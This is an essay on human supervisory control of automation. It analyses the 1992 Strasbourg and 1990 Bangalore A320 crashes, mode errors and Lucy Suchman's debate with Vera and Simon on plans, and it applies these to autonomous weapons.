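# Whether human operators can anticipate and control automated systems when conditions change

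## What it means to anticipate and control an automated system

Automated systems fly airliners, fire air-defence missiles, drive cars and write software, and in most of these uses a person, the operator, still answers for the result, whether or not he or she steers by hand. Engineers use the term "supervisory control" when the operator sets goals and watches while a machine carries out the moment-to-moment actions. This arrangement depends on the operator knowing roughly what the machine will do and being able to change or stop it when it goes wrong. Researchers, engineers, armed forces and lawyers disagree about whether people keep these abilities once conditions depart from the plan. When an Air Inter airliner crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992, the crew had kept nearly all their means of control but no longer understood what the aircraft was doing.

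### The descent towards Strasbourg

The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs the flight of an Airbus A320 from its recorders. The aircraft was approaching Strasbourg at night and in cloud. The captain had planned to descend towards runway 23 along a radio beam and then circle by eye to runway 05, the one in use. When the controller warned of a delay, the captain switched to an approach to runway 05 that relied on a radio beacon, with no beam to mark the slope, and accepted radar guidance to shorten it. He correctly converted the chart's 5.5% slope into an angle of 3.3 degrees. The descent began 11 nautical miles from the beacon, as the procedure required. The aircraft settled at a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountainside at 2,620 feet, 58 seconds after starting down, killing 87 of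 the 96 people aboard.

A mode is a machine setting that determines what a given input does. On the A320's autopilot, the descent knob set feet per minute in vertical-speed mode and degrees in flight-path-angle mode. The same small window displayed both values. It showed vertical speed in hundreds, so "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, while "3.3" meant 3.3 degrees. The numerals were three times as large as the letters that named the mode. The button for changing mode was in the middle of the panel, some way from the knob. An identical button right beside the knob changed the altitude reading to metres.

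How far apart the two commands lie is a matter of trigonometry:

vertical speed = ground speed × tan(angle of descent)

At a ground speed of 140 knots, the intended angle of 3.3 degrees gives a descent rate of about 820 feet per minute (140 × 101.3 × 0.0577, where 101.3 converts knots to feet per minute and 0.0577 is the tangent of 3.3 degrees). This is close to the round figure of 800 for normal approach speed in the Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993). The French text of the official report, from the accident investigation bureau BEA, puts this aircraft's ground speed at about 170 knots, at which 3.3 degrees gives about 990 feet per minute. The aircraft was descending at 3,300 feet per minute, between three and four times the rate the crew probably had in mind. At 170 knots, that is a slope of about 11 degrees, the angle at which the aircraft struck.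 It lost nearly 2,400 feet over the three nautical miles between the start of the descent and the mountain, whereas the charted slope would have used up about 1,000 feet.

Why the crew commanded such a rate remains uncertain. The Commission of Investigation kept three hypotheses and rated two of them "quite probable". In the first, the crew believed that flight-path-angle mode was active because they had forgotten to change mode or had pressed the wrong button. That would be a mode error, an action that is right for the mode the operator believes is active but wrong for the mode that is active. In the second, the captain knew that he was in vertical-speed mode but set "33" from memory because 3.3 was the number in his briefing. That would be a different kind of slip, a wrong number in the right mode, though the same window makes both errors easy. The third was a fault in the control panel,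 which the investigators thought not very probable but could not exclude. Strasbourg is therefore a likely but unproven case of mode error. On all three hypotheses, the crew failed to notice what followed.

### What the crew believed

A mental model is the operator's working idea of how the machine behaves, used to predict what it will do. Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of the current situation. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army on air-defence command, adopts the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, comprehends what it means and projects what comes next. An operator can have an excellent mental model of an autopilot but poor awareness of which mode it is in at the moment.

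Operators need a mental model of the system because they cannot watch everything all the time. According to the Commission of Investigation, an operator has to assume between checks that the system is still behaving as his model predicts, or he would have to check constantly. If he is too confident, he misses what is happening, and if he is not confident enough, he has no attention left for anything else. Both Strasbourg pilots were new to the aircraft, with 162 and 61 hours on it. The investigators cited an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours on a new-generation aircraft to form a clear idea of how much they know about it and what they don't know.

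The last minute of the flight fits this description fairly well. The vertical-speed indicator should have turned amber about 40 seconds before impact. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain noticed that the aircraft was going too fast and extended the airbrakes, without asking why the speed was rising. Sixteen seconds before impact, he remarked that they would have to watch that it did not descend, while the co-pilot was talking about their sideways position relative to the approach track. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) concluded that the crew had focused on horizontal navigation and on setting the flaps and landing gear, and had left vertical navigation entirely to the automatic equipment. The crew had perceived some of the signs but did not comprehend them, and so did not project where the aircraft would be in half a minute.

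Other crews have shown the same pattern. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports, and found that crews generally discover such a gap from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour and seldom from the displays, when they may have too little time left to respond. They call it an automation surprise when a machine does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did expect. In the accident near Strasbourg, the voice recording contains hardly any sign that the crew was ever surprised.

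### Three grains of anticipation

Whether an operator can anticipate a machine is really several questions, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one.

At the finest level, anticipating an automated system means predicting what it will do in the next few seconds, given its current settings and the input it has just received. The Strasbourg crew got this prediction wrong. Watching the aircraft's first response would not have helped them much, because the autopilot limited how sharply it pitched the nose down. Commands of 1,050 and 6,000 feet per minute would have started the descent with the same vertical acceleration, and only the duration of that acceleration would have differed.

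At a coarser grain, the operator has to foresee the machine's sequence of acts over a whole mission, such as a flight, a week on watch or a long programming job, in circumstances that nobody yet knows in detail. The captain's expectations at this grain were broadly sound. He had the right starting point, slope and heights to check on the way down, but the error in the next act made them useless. An operator can also predict a single act correctly without being able to foresee how the machine will behave over the mission. Hawley and colleagues describe how US forces in the two Gulf wars ran the Patriot missile system in a fully automatic mode with an operator monitoring. An operator could be confident that the system would engage what it classified as a ballistic missile, but could not predict which tracks it would misclassify. Some of those errors led to attacks on its own side.

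The third level of detail concerns the limits of what the machine can do. On the A320, the largest vertical speed a pilot could select was 6,000 feet per minute. Knowing this would not have helped a pilot on that approach, because 3,300 feet per minute is well within the limit. But it could matter a good deal to someone deciding where the autopilot may operate and how much height above the ground it needs.

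A fix that helps operators anticipate a system at one level of detail may not help at others. In *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the Commission of Investigation asked for unambiguous units in the window and for the selected descent value to appear on the pilots' main flight display. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, two zeros were later added to the window so that the command would read "-3300". That change makes the system's next action easier to foresee, but it doesn't help a pilot predict how the rest of the approach will go.

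### Steering, stopping and recovering

Control can also be divided into steering, stopping and recovering. Steering means changing what the system does while it keeps running. Stopping means ending or preventing an unwanted action. Recovering means restoring an acceptable state after such an action, as far as possible.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan's ladder of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, shows that an operator can have some forms of control without others. It has ten rungs, from a computer that offers no help to one that does everything and ignores the operator. On the fifth rung, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. On the sixth, it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. An operator with only that veto can stop the machine but cannot steer it. On the seventh, the computer acts and then informs the operator, who can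 only try to undo the action. That may be possible for a mistaken change to a file, but not for a missile that has hit a friendly aircraft.

What counts as stopping also depends on the process. A car can pull over, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and disconnecting the autopilot during a descent doesn't stop the descent. Near Strasbourg the crew could steer throughout. The autopilot followed their heading changes, and the airbrakes worked. They could also have broken off the approach until a few seconds before the crash, but they didn't try because, as they understood the flight, they had no reason to.

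So a crew can have control without anticipation, as this one did, and still not be saved by it. A crew can also anticipate what will happen without being able to control it. The A320 could announce "four hundred" when it came within 400 feet of the ground, but Air Inter had not switched this call on. The Commission of Investigation calculated that it would have sounded three to four seconds before impact. The crew would then have known fairly exactly what was about to happen, but too late to prevent it.

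### Why delay matters

A dynamic situation keeps changing whether or not the operator acts, so delay can make it worse. An aircraft descending at 3,300 feet per minute loses 55 feet for every second the operator pauses to think, compared with about 13 feet at the normal rate. By contrast, a wrong formula in a spreadsheet that nobody is using will be no worse tomorrow.

An intervention works only if the warning comes early enough for the operator to react and the machine to respond. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the ground is approaching too fast. In the investigators' computer simulation, such a system would have given its first useful alarm about 18 seconds before impact. In flight tests, trained pilots took an average of five to six seconds to react, and the aircraft needed about seven more to stop descending under autopilot. The recovery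 would therefore have taken up to about 13 seconds, leaving about five to spare.

The Commission of Investigation warned against relying on this calculation, since an average reaction time does not determine what a particular crew will do. It imagined the same alarm sounding at the same moment in two airlines. In one, charts warn of false alarms on this approach, and the device has already been giving them. The investigators thought it extremely unlikely that this crew would have reacted in time. They thought a timely reaction highly likely in the other airline, where procedures avoid false alarms and crews train to pull up by reflex. Whether an operator can keep control in the time available depends on what the operator believes when the alarm sounds, and the investigators noted that an established understanding of a situation can be "spectacularly resistant" to evidence against it.

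In dynamic work, demands also tend to come in bursts. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe quiet periods when people set their own pace and busy periods when events set it. Woods and Sarter add that trouble increases the need to monitor, communicate and divide attention, so a machine that is awkward to instruct becomes a burden at the worst time. The Strasbourg crew had relaxed while the controller guided them by radar. Then they had to correct their track, prepare the aircraft for landing and start the descent within about a minute.

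### Four answers and where they part

There are four broad, competing answers to whether people can anticipate and control automated systems when conditions change. The first is that no plan can fix behaviour in advance, because people work out what to do in response to circumstances and use the plan as one resource among others. The second, represented by Woods and Sarter, is that surprises are breakdowns in coordination between people and machines, which better design and training can repair. The third is more pessimistic and holds that people who supervise a system become less capable, because they lose track of the process and lose skill by no longer doing the work. The fourth is that people can secure control before they use a machine, by testing it and limiting where, when and on what it may act.

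A person could hold parts of several of these answers. They differ first in how detailed the operator's anticipation must be. For someone who relies on control before use, the operator does not need to foresee each act if the system's outer limits are firm enough. Those who want better coordination think the operator must be able to foresee the system's next act. Sceptics about plans mainly dispute a level of detail between these two, the idea that anyone can set out the course of a whole mission beforehand.

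They also disagree about what would have helped near Strasbourg. If the problem was coordination, a clearer display window might have been enough. If long periods of monitoring reduce attention, a crew that had stopped checking the vertical path could have missed the next error too, whatever the window showed. Someone who favours prior control would rely more on a tested alarm and a practised response than on the pilots noticing a problem. Someone sceptical of plans would reply that the alarm and the practised response cover only the deviations that somebody anticipated, and that the captain had already changed his approach once in the ten minutes before the crash because three aircraft were waiting to take off.

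## The case that plans cannot fix behaviour in advance

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made the best-known argument that plans cannot fix behaviour in advance, which she developed by watching people struggle with a photocopier. *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) traces her book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) to her 1984 dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, and to a study at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). She published an expanded edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, in 2007.

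In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the PARC report behind the book, Suchman (1985) argued that people act by responding to the circumstances they find. They make plans beforehand, or accounts afterwards, as aids to thinking and talking about what they do. She called this "situated action". She was arguing with researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science who held that purposeful action consists of carrying out a plan, a sequence of steps in which each creates the conditions for the next. In their view, the plan prescribes action at any level of detail, so anyone who knew it could foresee the behaviour, and an engineer could build a machine that recognised its user's plan and helped with it.

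### What a plan leaves open

In the book, Suchman imagines a canoeist who looks over a set of rapids and plans a course before running them. *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993) quotes her as saying that, among the currents, "you effectively abandon the plan" and fall back on whatever skills you have. But in a companion sentence, reproduced in the quotation collection *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, she says the plan's purpose is to put the canoeist in the best position to use those skills.

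The 1985 report opens with a comparison between two navigators, which Suchman took from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in the western Pacific, starts with an objective and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argues that the European actually steers in much the same way as the Trukese, and that the chart only makes his steering easier to describe.

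Suchman used an exercise by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel to argue that making these plans more detailed would not fix behaviour more fully. Garfinkel asked students to write down a short conversation on the left of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. Whenever he demanded more precision, the task grew, because each explanation introduced more things to explain. The students gave up when he told them to assume that he would know only what they had literally written.

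Instructions have the same kind of gap. A shopping list specifies what to buy, but not which aisle to visit first or how to choose between two brands. In Suchman's view, this vagueness is not a defect, since whoever writes a plan cannot know the circumstances in which someone will use it.

The regress shows that no description of an action is complete, but not that every omission matters. Engineers can ignore most omissions and remove others by controlling the setting, as they do when they lay track for a railway. Suchman's argument is therefore strongest where nobody controls the setting and something the description leaves out can change the outcome.

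### The photocopier that could not see its users

Xerox had heard that customers found one of its large copiers "too complicated", which puzzled the designers. Suchman spent about 20 hours watching new users in offices. They were visibly confused, and she was too, so she decided she needed video. For the main study she used the same copier with an "expert help system" attached, a program meant to give each user the right instruction at the right time.

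The program first displayed questions about the user's originals and the copies they wanted. It used the answers to identify the job and select a stored plan for it, and from then on it treated that plan as the user's own. Each display ended with an instruction whose effect the copier's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover. After each detectable change, the program checked the requirements of the plan's last step. If one was not met, it went back to the step that would meet it and displayed that step's instruction.

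This arrangement was clever and sometimes worked very well. When two users repeated a job because their original was too large for standard paper, the copier skipped the instructions for loading the document. It had no record of their first attempt and no sensor for the document on the glass, but it showed the right display because the cover was closed.

Suchman left first-time users of the machine alone with tasks that she knew caused trouble. She encouraged them to work in pairs, though not all did, because two people sharing a job have to tell each other what they think is going on, and their talk gave her a record of their reasoning. She set out the transcripts in four columns. The first held what the users did and said that the machine could not detect, the second the few actions that its sensors registered, the third the effects that the users could see, and the fourth the designers'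 reason for each response.

One pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier could make these only from loose pages, so they first had to make an unbound master copy using a part called the Bound Document Aid. They opened it, laid the document on the glass and then saw an instruction to slide "the document cover" to the left. They couldn't find the cover, which was inside the open unit. The table shows the resulting trouble in Suchman's columns.

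| Users, out of the machine's reach | What the sensors registered | What the users saw | Designers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| They tug at a belt, then decide that the whole unit must be the "document cover" | Nothing | An explanation that the cover shields their eyes | Users may wonder why the step is necessary |
| They think that they are closing the cover | The whole unit is closed | The earlier instruction, to open the unit | Copying a bound document requires an open unit |
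| They reread the steps, find them all done and wait for the copier to start by itself | Nothing | The same instruction | The required step is still outstanding |
| They ask why they should release the unit again, and conclude that the document is lying wrongly on the glass | Nothing about the document's position | An explanation that opening the unit allows them to place the document | The explanation is the same for every user |
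| Back at the cover instruction, they notice the word "slide" and find the real cover | The cover is closed | The instruction to start | All requirements are met |

The program treated a closed unit as one the user had not yet opened. These users had opened it, placed their document and then closed it again by mistake, but the sensors registered only that it was closed. The users, in turn, believed the copier could perceive far more than it could. When it repeated the instruction to open the unit, they supposed it had noticed something wrong with the document's position. That would have been a sensible guess about a human helper, who repeats an instruction because the first attempt fell short, but the program was responding as if they had never opened the unit.

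Another pair made the same mistake and, when the instruction reappeared, at first took it as proof that they had succeeded, though one of them remarked that she had not slid anything to the left and had "just banged it down". Suchman traces this misreading to the convention in conversation that a new instruction implies the previous action was acceptable.

That convention can also hide an error completely. One copier user put a single page into a document handler meant for the whole stack. The sensors registered a document, and the copier made four copies of the page and displayed a message that they were done. She took this as confirmation and loaded the second page, while the program was waiting for her to remove the originals. The autopilot near Strasbourg also accepted "33" and began to descend, and nothing in its response showed the crew that they had misunderstood what they had asked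 for.

Suchman's evidence shows in detail how a misunderstanding can persist on both sides, but not how often this happens, because she chose difficult tasks and beginners and printed selected episodes. Beginners at a copier also differ from trained pilots, although the beginners had the advantage that the copier waited while they worked out what to do. A better label on the cover would have prevented the loop, and Suchman concedes that a simple test for more than one page could have caught the single-page error, though she thought other versions of the problem would be harder to test for. More generally, she argues that the designers gave the copier a description of the situation instead of access to it, so it helped only when the description happened to match the situation.

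### Vera and Simon's reply

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University thought Suchman had attacked a caricature. Simon was a founder of artificial intelligence. The two defended the idea of a physical symbol system, which turns what it senses into symbols (patterns that stand for something), stores and transforms them, and produces other symbols that cause movement. They argued that nothing in situated action is beyond such a system.

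They found the canoe example "extremely counterintuitive". Someone who expects to abandon the plan in the middle of the rapids is not expert enough to be there, they wrote, and would risk going over a waterfall. Stunt performers, they noted, often put nearly all their work into planning because it keeps them from getting hurt. They added that pilots practise in simulators so that they will have less to work out in the air, but still need plans for avoiding serious errors.

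Their main argument was that most plans are not fixed lists of actions. A good plan for the rapids includes a general route and ways of recovering from deviations. The difference is easy to write down. A fixed plan is a list:

a₁, a₂, a₃, …

A plan in Vera and Simon's sense is a strategy that determines each action from current information:

aₜ = π(oₜ, g)

Here oₜ is what the actor perceives at time t, g is the goal and π is the stored rule that connects them with an action. A driver might have the rule "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left". The driver can apply it without being aware of it, because practice can make a symbolic process unconscious. The rule doesn't have to list every complication, such as a fork, because other rules direct the driver's attention and determine which branch counts as "the road".

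This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that plans have no influence on action while it is under way, but it does much less to show that action can be anticipated. An observer who knows the rule can work out the response to a given bend, but can't list the turns of the wheel before learning where the road goes. Vera and Simon's reply doesn't refute the practical part of Suchman's claim, and arguably implies it. If behaviour depends on current information, nobody can predict its whole course without having that information in advance.

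*Cognitive Science* published the exchange with several replies, including Suchman's *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). Her other statements on plans are milder than the doctrine that Vera and Simon attacked, and they acknowledged in a footnote that she softens the canoe example on the same page. Elsewhere in the 1987 book she compares a plan to a map, in a sentence that *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv* (Svein, 2023) places at the head of a commentary. It would be absurd to claim that a map controls a traveller's movements, but maps are still useful to travellers. She also accepts that a plan can represent an action so that people can think about it beforehand, but she disputes that the plan has the same structure as the action. In the 2007 edition she treats planning as an activity in its own right, with consequences for the people who organise their work around plans.

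The computer scientist Philip Agre built programs that improvised. He and his colleague David Chapman distinguished plans that work as programs from plans that work as communications. A simple interpreter can execute a program, which then determines what its user does. Using a communication is more like following a friend's directions, where the traveller has to work out which building is "the big church". In *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993), his reply to Vera and Simon, Agre objected that they had restated their opponents' claims in terms that were almost bound to make them look symbolic.

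Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, accused Vera and Simon of a category error in treating the structures in a brain as the same kind of thing as the symbols that people write and read. *Situated cognition*, a philosophical paper on the dispute, credits Vera and Simon with rebutting many of the claims but holds that they overlooked an important reading of the situated argument.

The exchange could not settle whether people think in symbols, partly because Vera and Simon's definition was so broad. It counted even an unreflective turn of the steering wheel as symbol processing, so watching drivers could never produce a counterexample. The exchange also did not settle whether anyone can write a strategy whose conditions cover what will actually turn up, or build a machine that recognises those conditions reliably, and these are the questions that matter to an operator. Vera and Simon granted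 that an internal picture of a real scene is "highly incomplete and may be inaccurate", and that artificial intelligence had simulated the necessary perception only with great difficulty.

### A correct program for the wrong world

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith opened *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with a false alarm because it involved no malfunction in the ordinary sense. In October 1960 the new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The officers who assessed the warning doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. The radar had detected echoes from the rising moon. The system processed them as its designers intended, but the designers had not accounted for echoes from the moon.

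Smith pointed out that a program relies on a model of the world. Designers decide which kinds of object the model includes, such as missiles with certain speeds and paths, and write a specification in those terms. A mathematical proof can then show that the program meets the specification, but it doesn't compare either one with the world, so it cannot show that the model includes everything important. A program proved correct in this way can still report the moon as an attack.

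David Parnas advised the US government on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles, and resigned in 1985 because he thought nobody could produce trustworthy software for it. The designers could not know in advance how the missiles and decoys would behave, they could not test the system in a realistic nuclear attack, and a battle would be over before anyone could correct a mistake.

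Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, takes from Parnas a distinction between two kinds of reliability. One is whether a system carries out its specification, which simulated tests can check. The other is whether it can assess when the specification applies, which she thinks engineers can establish only through repeated trials in conditions close to actual use, or through experience with the system in service. She counts the lack of such trials among the reasons the US abandoned the programme, although the end of the Cold War had also removed much of its purpose.

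These arguments leave plenty of room for trustworthy automation. Airline autopilots fly every day, and their makers can learn from each flight. After 1960 the radar's designers could add the moon to their model, but they could not list everything else they had not thought of. The officers at Thule made up for the moon's omission using knowledge that was in no specification, and they had time to confer.

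### Rules that presuppose judgement

Suchman brought the two lines of argument together in April 2016, in a briefing paper for the UN weapons talks in Geneva. The paper dealt with lethal autonomous weapon systems, which identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. She considered only human targets, including people in buildings and vehicles, and excluded defensive weapons that respond to unambiguous signals from an uninhabited device. Her argument therefore does not cover a system that shoots down incoming missiles, unless it mistakes something else for a missile.

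Suchman argues that a military rule works differently from a line of code, which makes soldiers harder to automate than their duty to follow rules might suggest. Nobody knows the precise conditions of combat beforehand, so a soldier must judge whether an order or a law covers the present case. The rule cannot specify this judgement, since any further rule for applying it would need judgement as well. On her account, designers of autonomous machines must instead state unambiguously under what conditions the machine should act.

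Her example is the principle of distinction, the legal duty to tell legitimate targets from people an attacker must spare. She argues that to build this principle into a weapon, programmers would need a definition of a civilian that a recognition algorithm could use. The law does not provide one. On her reading, the 1949 Geneva Convention calls for "common sense", and the 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Many fighters wear no uniform, a wounded or surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target, and opponents work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave.

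She adds that judgement takes time. Automation speeds up engagements, leaving people less time to assess them, so it can make human control impossible even where the rules still require it.

Suchman says her case rests on empirical evidence, not principle. She found no progress in giving machines situation awareness in open-ended settings and concluded that the problem was at least unsolved, though she believed it was unsolvable. The lack of progress up to 2016 supports calling the problem unsolved, but the claim that it is unsolvable also depends on the argument about rules, particularly the premise that designers must write the conditions down.

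### What later systems have changed

That premise has weakened. Developers now train image and language models on very large numbers of examples instead of writing definitions of a rifle, a stretcher or raised hands. Such a model can describe an unfamiliar street scene in ordinary words, often picking out who appears to be armed or injured, and can answer questions about it that require some common sense. In 2016 Suchman thought that learning algorithms would not overcome the difficulty because they relied on specified data formats rather than open-ended input. That argument looks much less convincing now that a single model accepts ordinary photographs, speech and text. Her statement that cameras and other sensors could identify a human being but not make the necessary distinctions among people is too strong as a general claim about perception.

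The argument is stronger as a claim about legal status. Whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a guard or a farmer depends on what he has been doing and what he intends, which a picture may not show. A model can learn from people's labels only as far as the labels are right, and informed people disagree about these cases. Human soldiers face the same difficulty, as Suchman acknowledges, so it counts against automating the decision only if soldiers can use knowledge of the place, or can wait and ask, when the weapon cannot.

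Her warning about false positives would also still apply even if accuracy improved greatly. Suppose a system classifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians correctly in a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. It flags 99 of the fighters and 99 of the 9,900 civilians, so half the people it flags are civilians. Even at 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be civilians.

Training does not remove the problem that Parnas and Smith described. A trained model has no written specification of a civilian, so nobody can prove that it identifies civilians correctly. Confidence has to come from trials that resemble a battlefield where the enemy is trying to mislead the system. The same shift from written to learned behaviour affects AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks in many steps.

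Suchman's later work focuses less on what machines can perceive. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), she examines US efforts to automate the analysis of drone video and argues that talk of precision confuses whether a weapon hits its designated target with whether that target was legitimate. *Imaginaries of Omniscience* (2023) criticises the Defense Department's hope of complete, real-time awareness of its areas of operation, arguing that the military treats ambiguity in relations on the ground as noise to filter out. Better image recognition does not answer either criticism, because both concern how people decide who counts as an enemy before any video is recorded.

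## The case that surprises are failures of coordination

Suchman's copier users and the copier's help program worked from different versions of the same job, and for a time nothing in their exchange revealed the difference. David Woods of Ohio State University and Nadine Sarter, then at the University of Illinois, found similar mismatches between pilots and autopilots but were more hopeful about repairing them. With Charles Billings, who called for a "human-centered" approach in his book *Aviation Automation* (1996), they argued that a surprise is a breakdown in coordination between a human and a machine partner.

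A mode error takes both a pilot who has lost track of the active mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently from mode to mode. But after an accident, as Woods and Sarter describe the usual argument, one side blames human error and the other blames too much automation. Both sides treat the pilot and the equipment as separate and assume that one of them failed. Woods and Sarter quote a satirical dictionary that defines an interface as "an arbitrary line of demarcation" for apportioning blame. They don't want to move the blame from pilots to designers either, because designers work under pressures of their own, such as cost and compatibility with older models.

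### Three conditions

In their account, surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together. The machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction, as when an autopilot levels off at an altitude the pilot set ten minutes earlier. The operator's mental model covers how the machine behaves in common situations but not in less common ones. And the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

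A household thermostat meets the first condition but doesn't surprise its owner, who knows the one rule it follows and can feel the result. An operator who hasn't just given an instruction has no particular reason to look for a response. He might still expect a change if he has a good mental model of the system, or notice it if the feedback is good. Without either, he is likely to learn of the change from its consequences.

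The three conditions easily occur together in indirect mode changes, where the system changes its own mode because of an earlier input, its internal rules or something its sensors have detected. "How in the world did we get into that mode?", the title of a paper by Sarter and Woods, is a question pilots ask after such changes.

### A mode change at Bangalore

The crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore, India, shows such a change from beginning to end. On 14 February 1990, in clear weather, the plane came down on a golf course short of the runway, and 92 of the 146 people aboard died. The pilot flying was making the first of ten check flights towards qualifying as captain, with a check pilot beside him. He had disconnected the autopilot and was steering by hand, but two other systems remained on. The autothrust set the engine power, and the flight directors, guidance bars on each pilot's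 display, indicated how to pitch the nose.

A pilot on approach must hold both a speed and a path, using engine power and the angle of the nose. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-231*, the aircraft can divide this work in two ways. In speed mode, the autothrust varies the power to hold the speed, so the pilot can use the nose to hold the path. In open descent mode, the engines stay at idle and the angle of the nose determines the speed. A pilot flying by hand in that mode must follow the flight director, or the speed will drift.

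At about 600 feet above the runway, the aircraft was in speed mode, as it should have been. The altitude selector was apparently set to about 3,300 feet above sea level, the minimum for the instrument approach the crew had first planned. The pilot flying had twice asked for 6,000 feet, the height to climb to if they abandoned the landing. As the aircraft neared 3,300 feet, the flight director automatically switched to altitude capture, the mode for levelling off. The pilot flying then asked for a descent rate of 700 feet per minute.

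The flight recorder did not store the selected altitude, so the check pilot's next action is probable but not proven. The court of inquiry, whose findings appear in the *Indian Airlines Accident Report* of India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2022), thought that he had probably meant to set 6,000 feet first but, having just heard "700", set 700 as the altitude. The runway is about 2,900 feet above sea level, so this target was underground. In the A320 of that time, changing the selected altitude during a capture cancelled the capture and put the system into open climb if the new target was above the aircraft, or open descent if it was below. Airbus's *A320 Accident* (2022) infers from a brief rise in thrust that he first turned the selector towards 6,000 feet, causing a moment of open climb, before the lower setting brought the engines to idle.

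The pilot flying kept using the nose to hold the path and relied on the engines to hold the speed, but the active mode works only if the pilot holds the speed. The speed fell from 132 to 106 knots in 26 seconds.

At about 300 feet the check pilot said that they were descending in "idle open descent". The pilot flying sensibly switched off his flight director, but the check pilot's was still on, and the autothrust returns to speed mode only when both are off. At about 160 feet the check pilot asked whether the autopilot was engaged. The first sign of alarm on the voice recording, "Hey, we are going down", came roughly six seconds before impact, just after an automatic protection had commanded full power. According to the court, full power would have prevented the crash only if the crew had selected it at least nine seconds before impact.

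Most of this matches Woods and Sarter's sequence, in which a trigger creates a false picture that lasts until the aircraft moves in a way nobody expected. But the check pilot named the mode before anyone showed alarm, so the crew had at least some of the information. They seem not to have realized that idle engines and a hand-flown path would together use up their speed. The cues to this were weak. The court found that the aircraft gave no warning when the autothrust brought the engines to idle on approach, that it displayed the mode in green rather than red, and that the thrust levers did not move when engine thrust changed.

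### "Performed as designed"

When Woods and Sarter presented evidence of coordination breakdowns, designers replied that the system had "performed as designed", that the crew's behaviour was "erratic" or that some people have trouble with modern technology. Woods and Sarter were paraphrasing many conversations, but they also quote a 1997 talk on Airbus's view of human factors, which attributed crashes of "trouble free aircraft" partly to "clear misuse of automation".

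A good deal of evidence from Bangalore supports this answer. The court found no defect in the aircraft, and the modes appear to have changed as designed. Each pilot's speed display, which the court called excellent, had an arrow pointing to the speed the aircraft would reach in ten seconds. Using open descent below 1,000 feet was against the rules. The Ministry of Civil Aviation rejected the court's suggestion that simulator training had neglected the danger, arguing that crews normally descend from cruise in that mode and learn to watch their speed. It also noted that a conference of A320 operators had supported thrust levers that do not move. The official cause was the pilots' failure to realise the gravity of the situation and move the levers, although they knew the aircraft was in open descent.

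Airbus nevertheless changed the aircraft. If a pilot changes the selected altitude during a capture, the aircraft now keeps descending at its current rate while the autothrust holds the speed. If the speed in open descent falls to the lowest a pilot may select, the system returns to speed mode. Airbus also added a spoken warning, "Speed, speed, speed", and a clearer indication that the engines are at idle. These changes don't prove the coordination theory, since a manufacturer may also want to protect pilots from their own mistakes. But they do show that "performed as designed" means only that nothing broke, as was also true when the radar at Thule reported the moon.

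The disagreement is partly about what an investigation should measure. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) contrasts a normative approach centred on the individual's thinking with one that treats making sense of events as work spread across people and equipment. The official finding on the cause at Bangalore is normative because it compares what the pilots realised with what they should have realised.

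If every accident involving a person and a machine counts as a coordination breakdown, no accident could be evidence against Woods and Sarter's alternative theory. It can be tested only where it predicts which features will cause surprises, as the three conditions do, and which changes will reduce them.

### How a small problem goes sour

Woods and Sarter connect these breakdowns with the "going sour" accident, a pattern that Woods and two colleagues first described from cases in anaesthesia. The people involved could in principle recover from a minor event, but they and their equipment turn it into a serious danger through a series of misunderstandings, omissions and ill-judged actions. Investigators call a crash in which a working aircraft flies into the ground "controlled flight into terrain". Woods and Sarter prefer "managed flight into terrain" for some of these crashes because the automation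 was flying and the crew was supervising it, a description that would fit the Strasbourg crash.

They identify such accidents by whether reviewers say afterwards that all the data were available and ask why nobody put them together. This test is loose because reviewers who know the outcome can say this about many accidents. The idea's explanation of why matters get worse is more useful.

Woods and Sarter take this explanation, the escalation principle, from *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994). Trouble and a faster pace add to people's work, so a machine that is awkward to operate burdens them most when they have the least time. The researcher Earl Wiener called such equipment "clumsy automation". At Bangalore, at about 600 feet, the check pilot had to set both the altitude for an abandoned landing and a new descent rate just as the flight director changed mode by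 itself. Earlier in the flight, he would have had time to find and correct a wrong number, but at this point only about 35 seconds remained.

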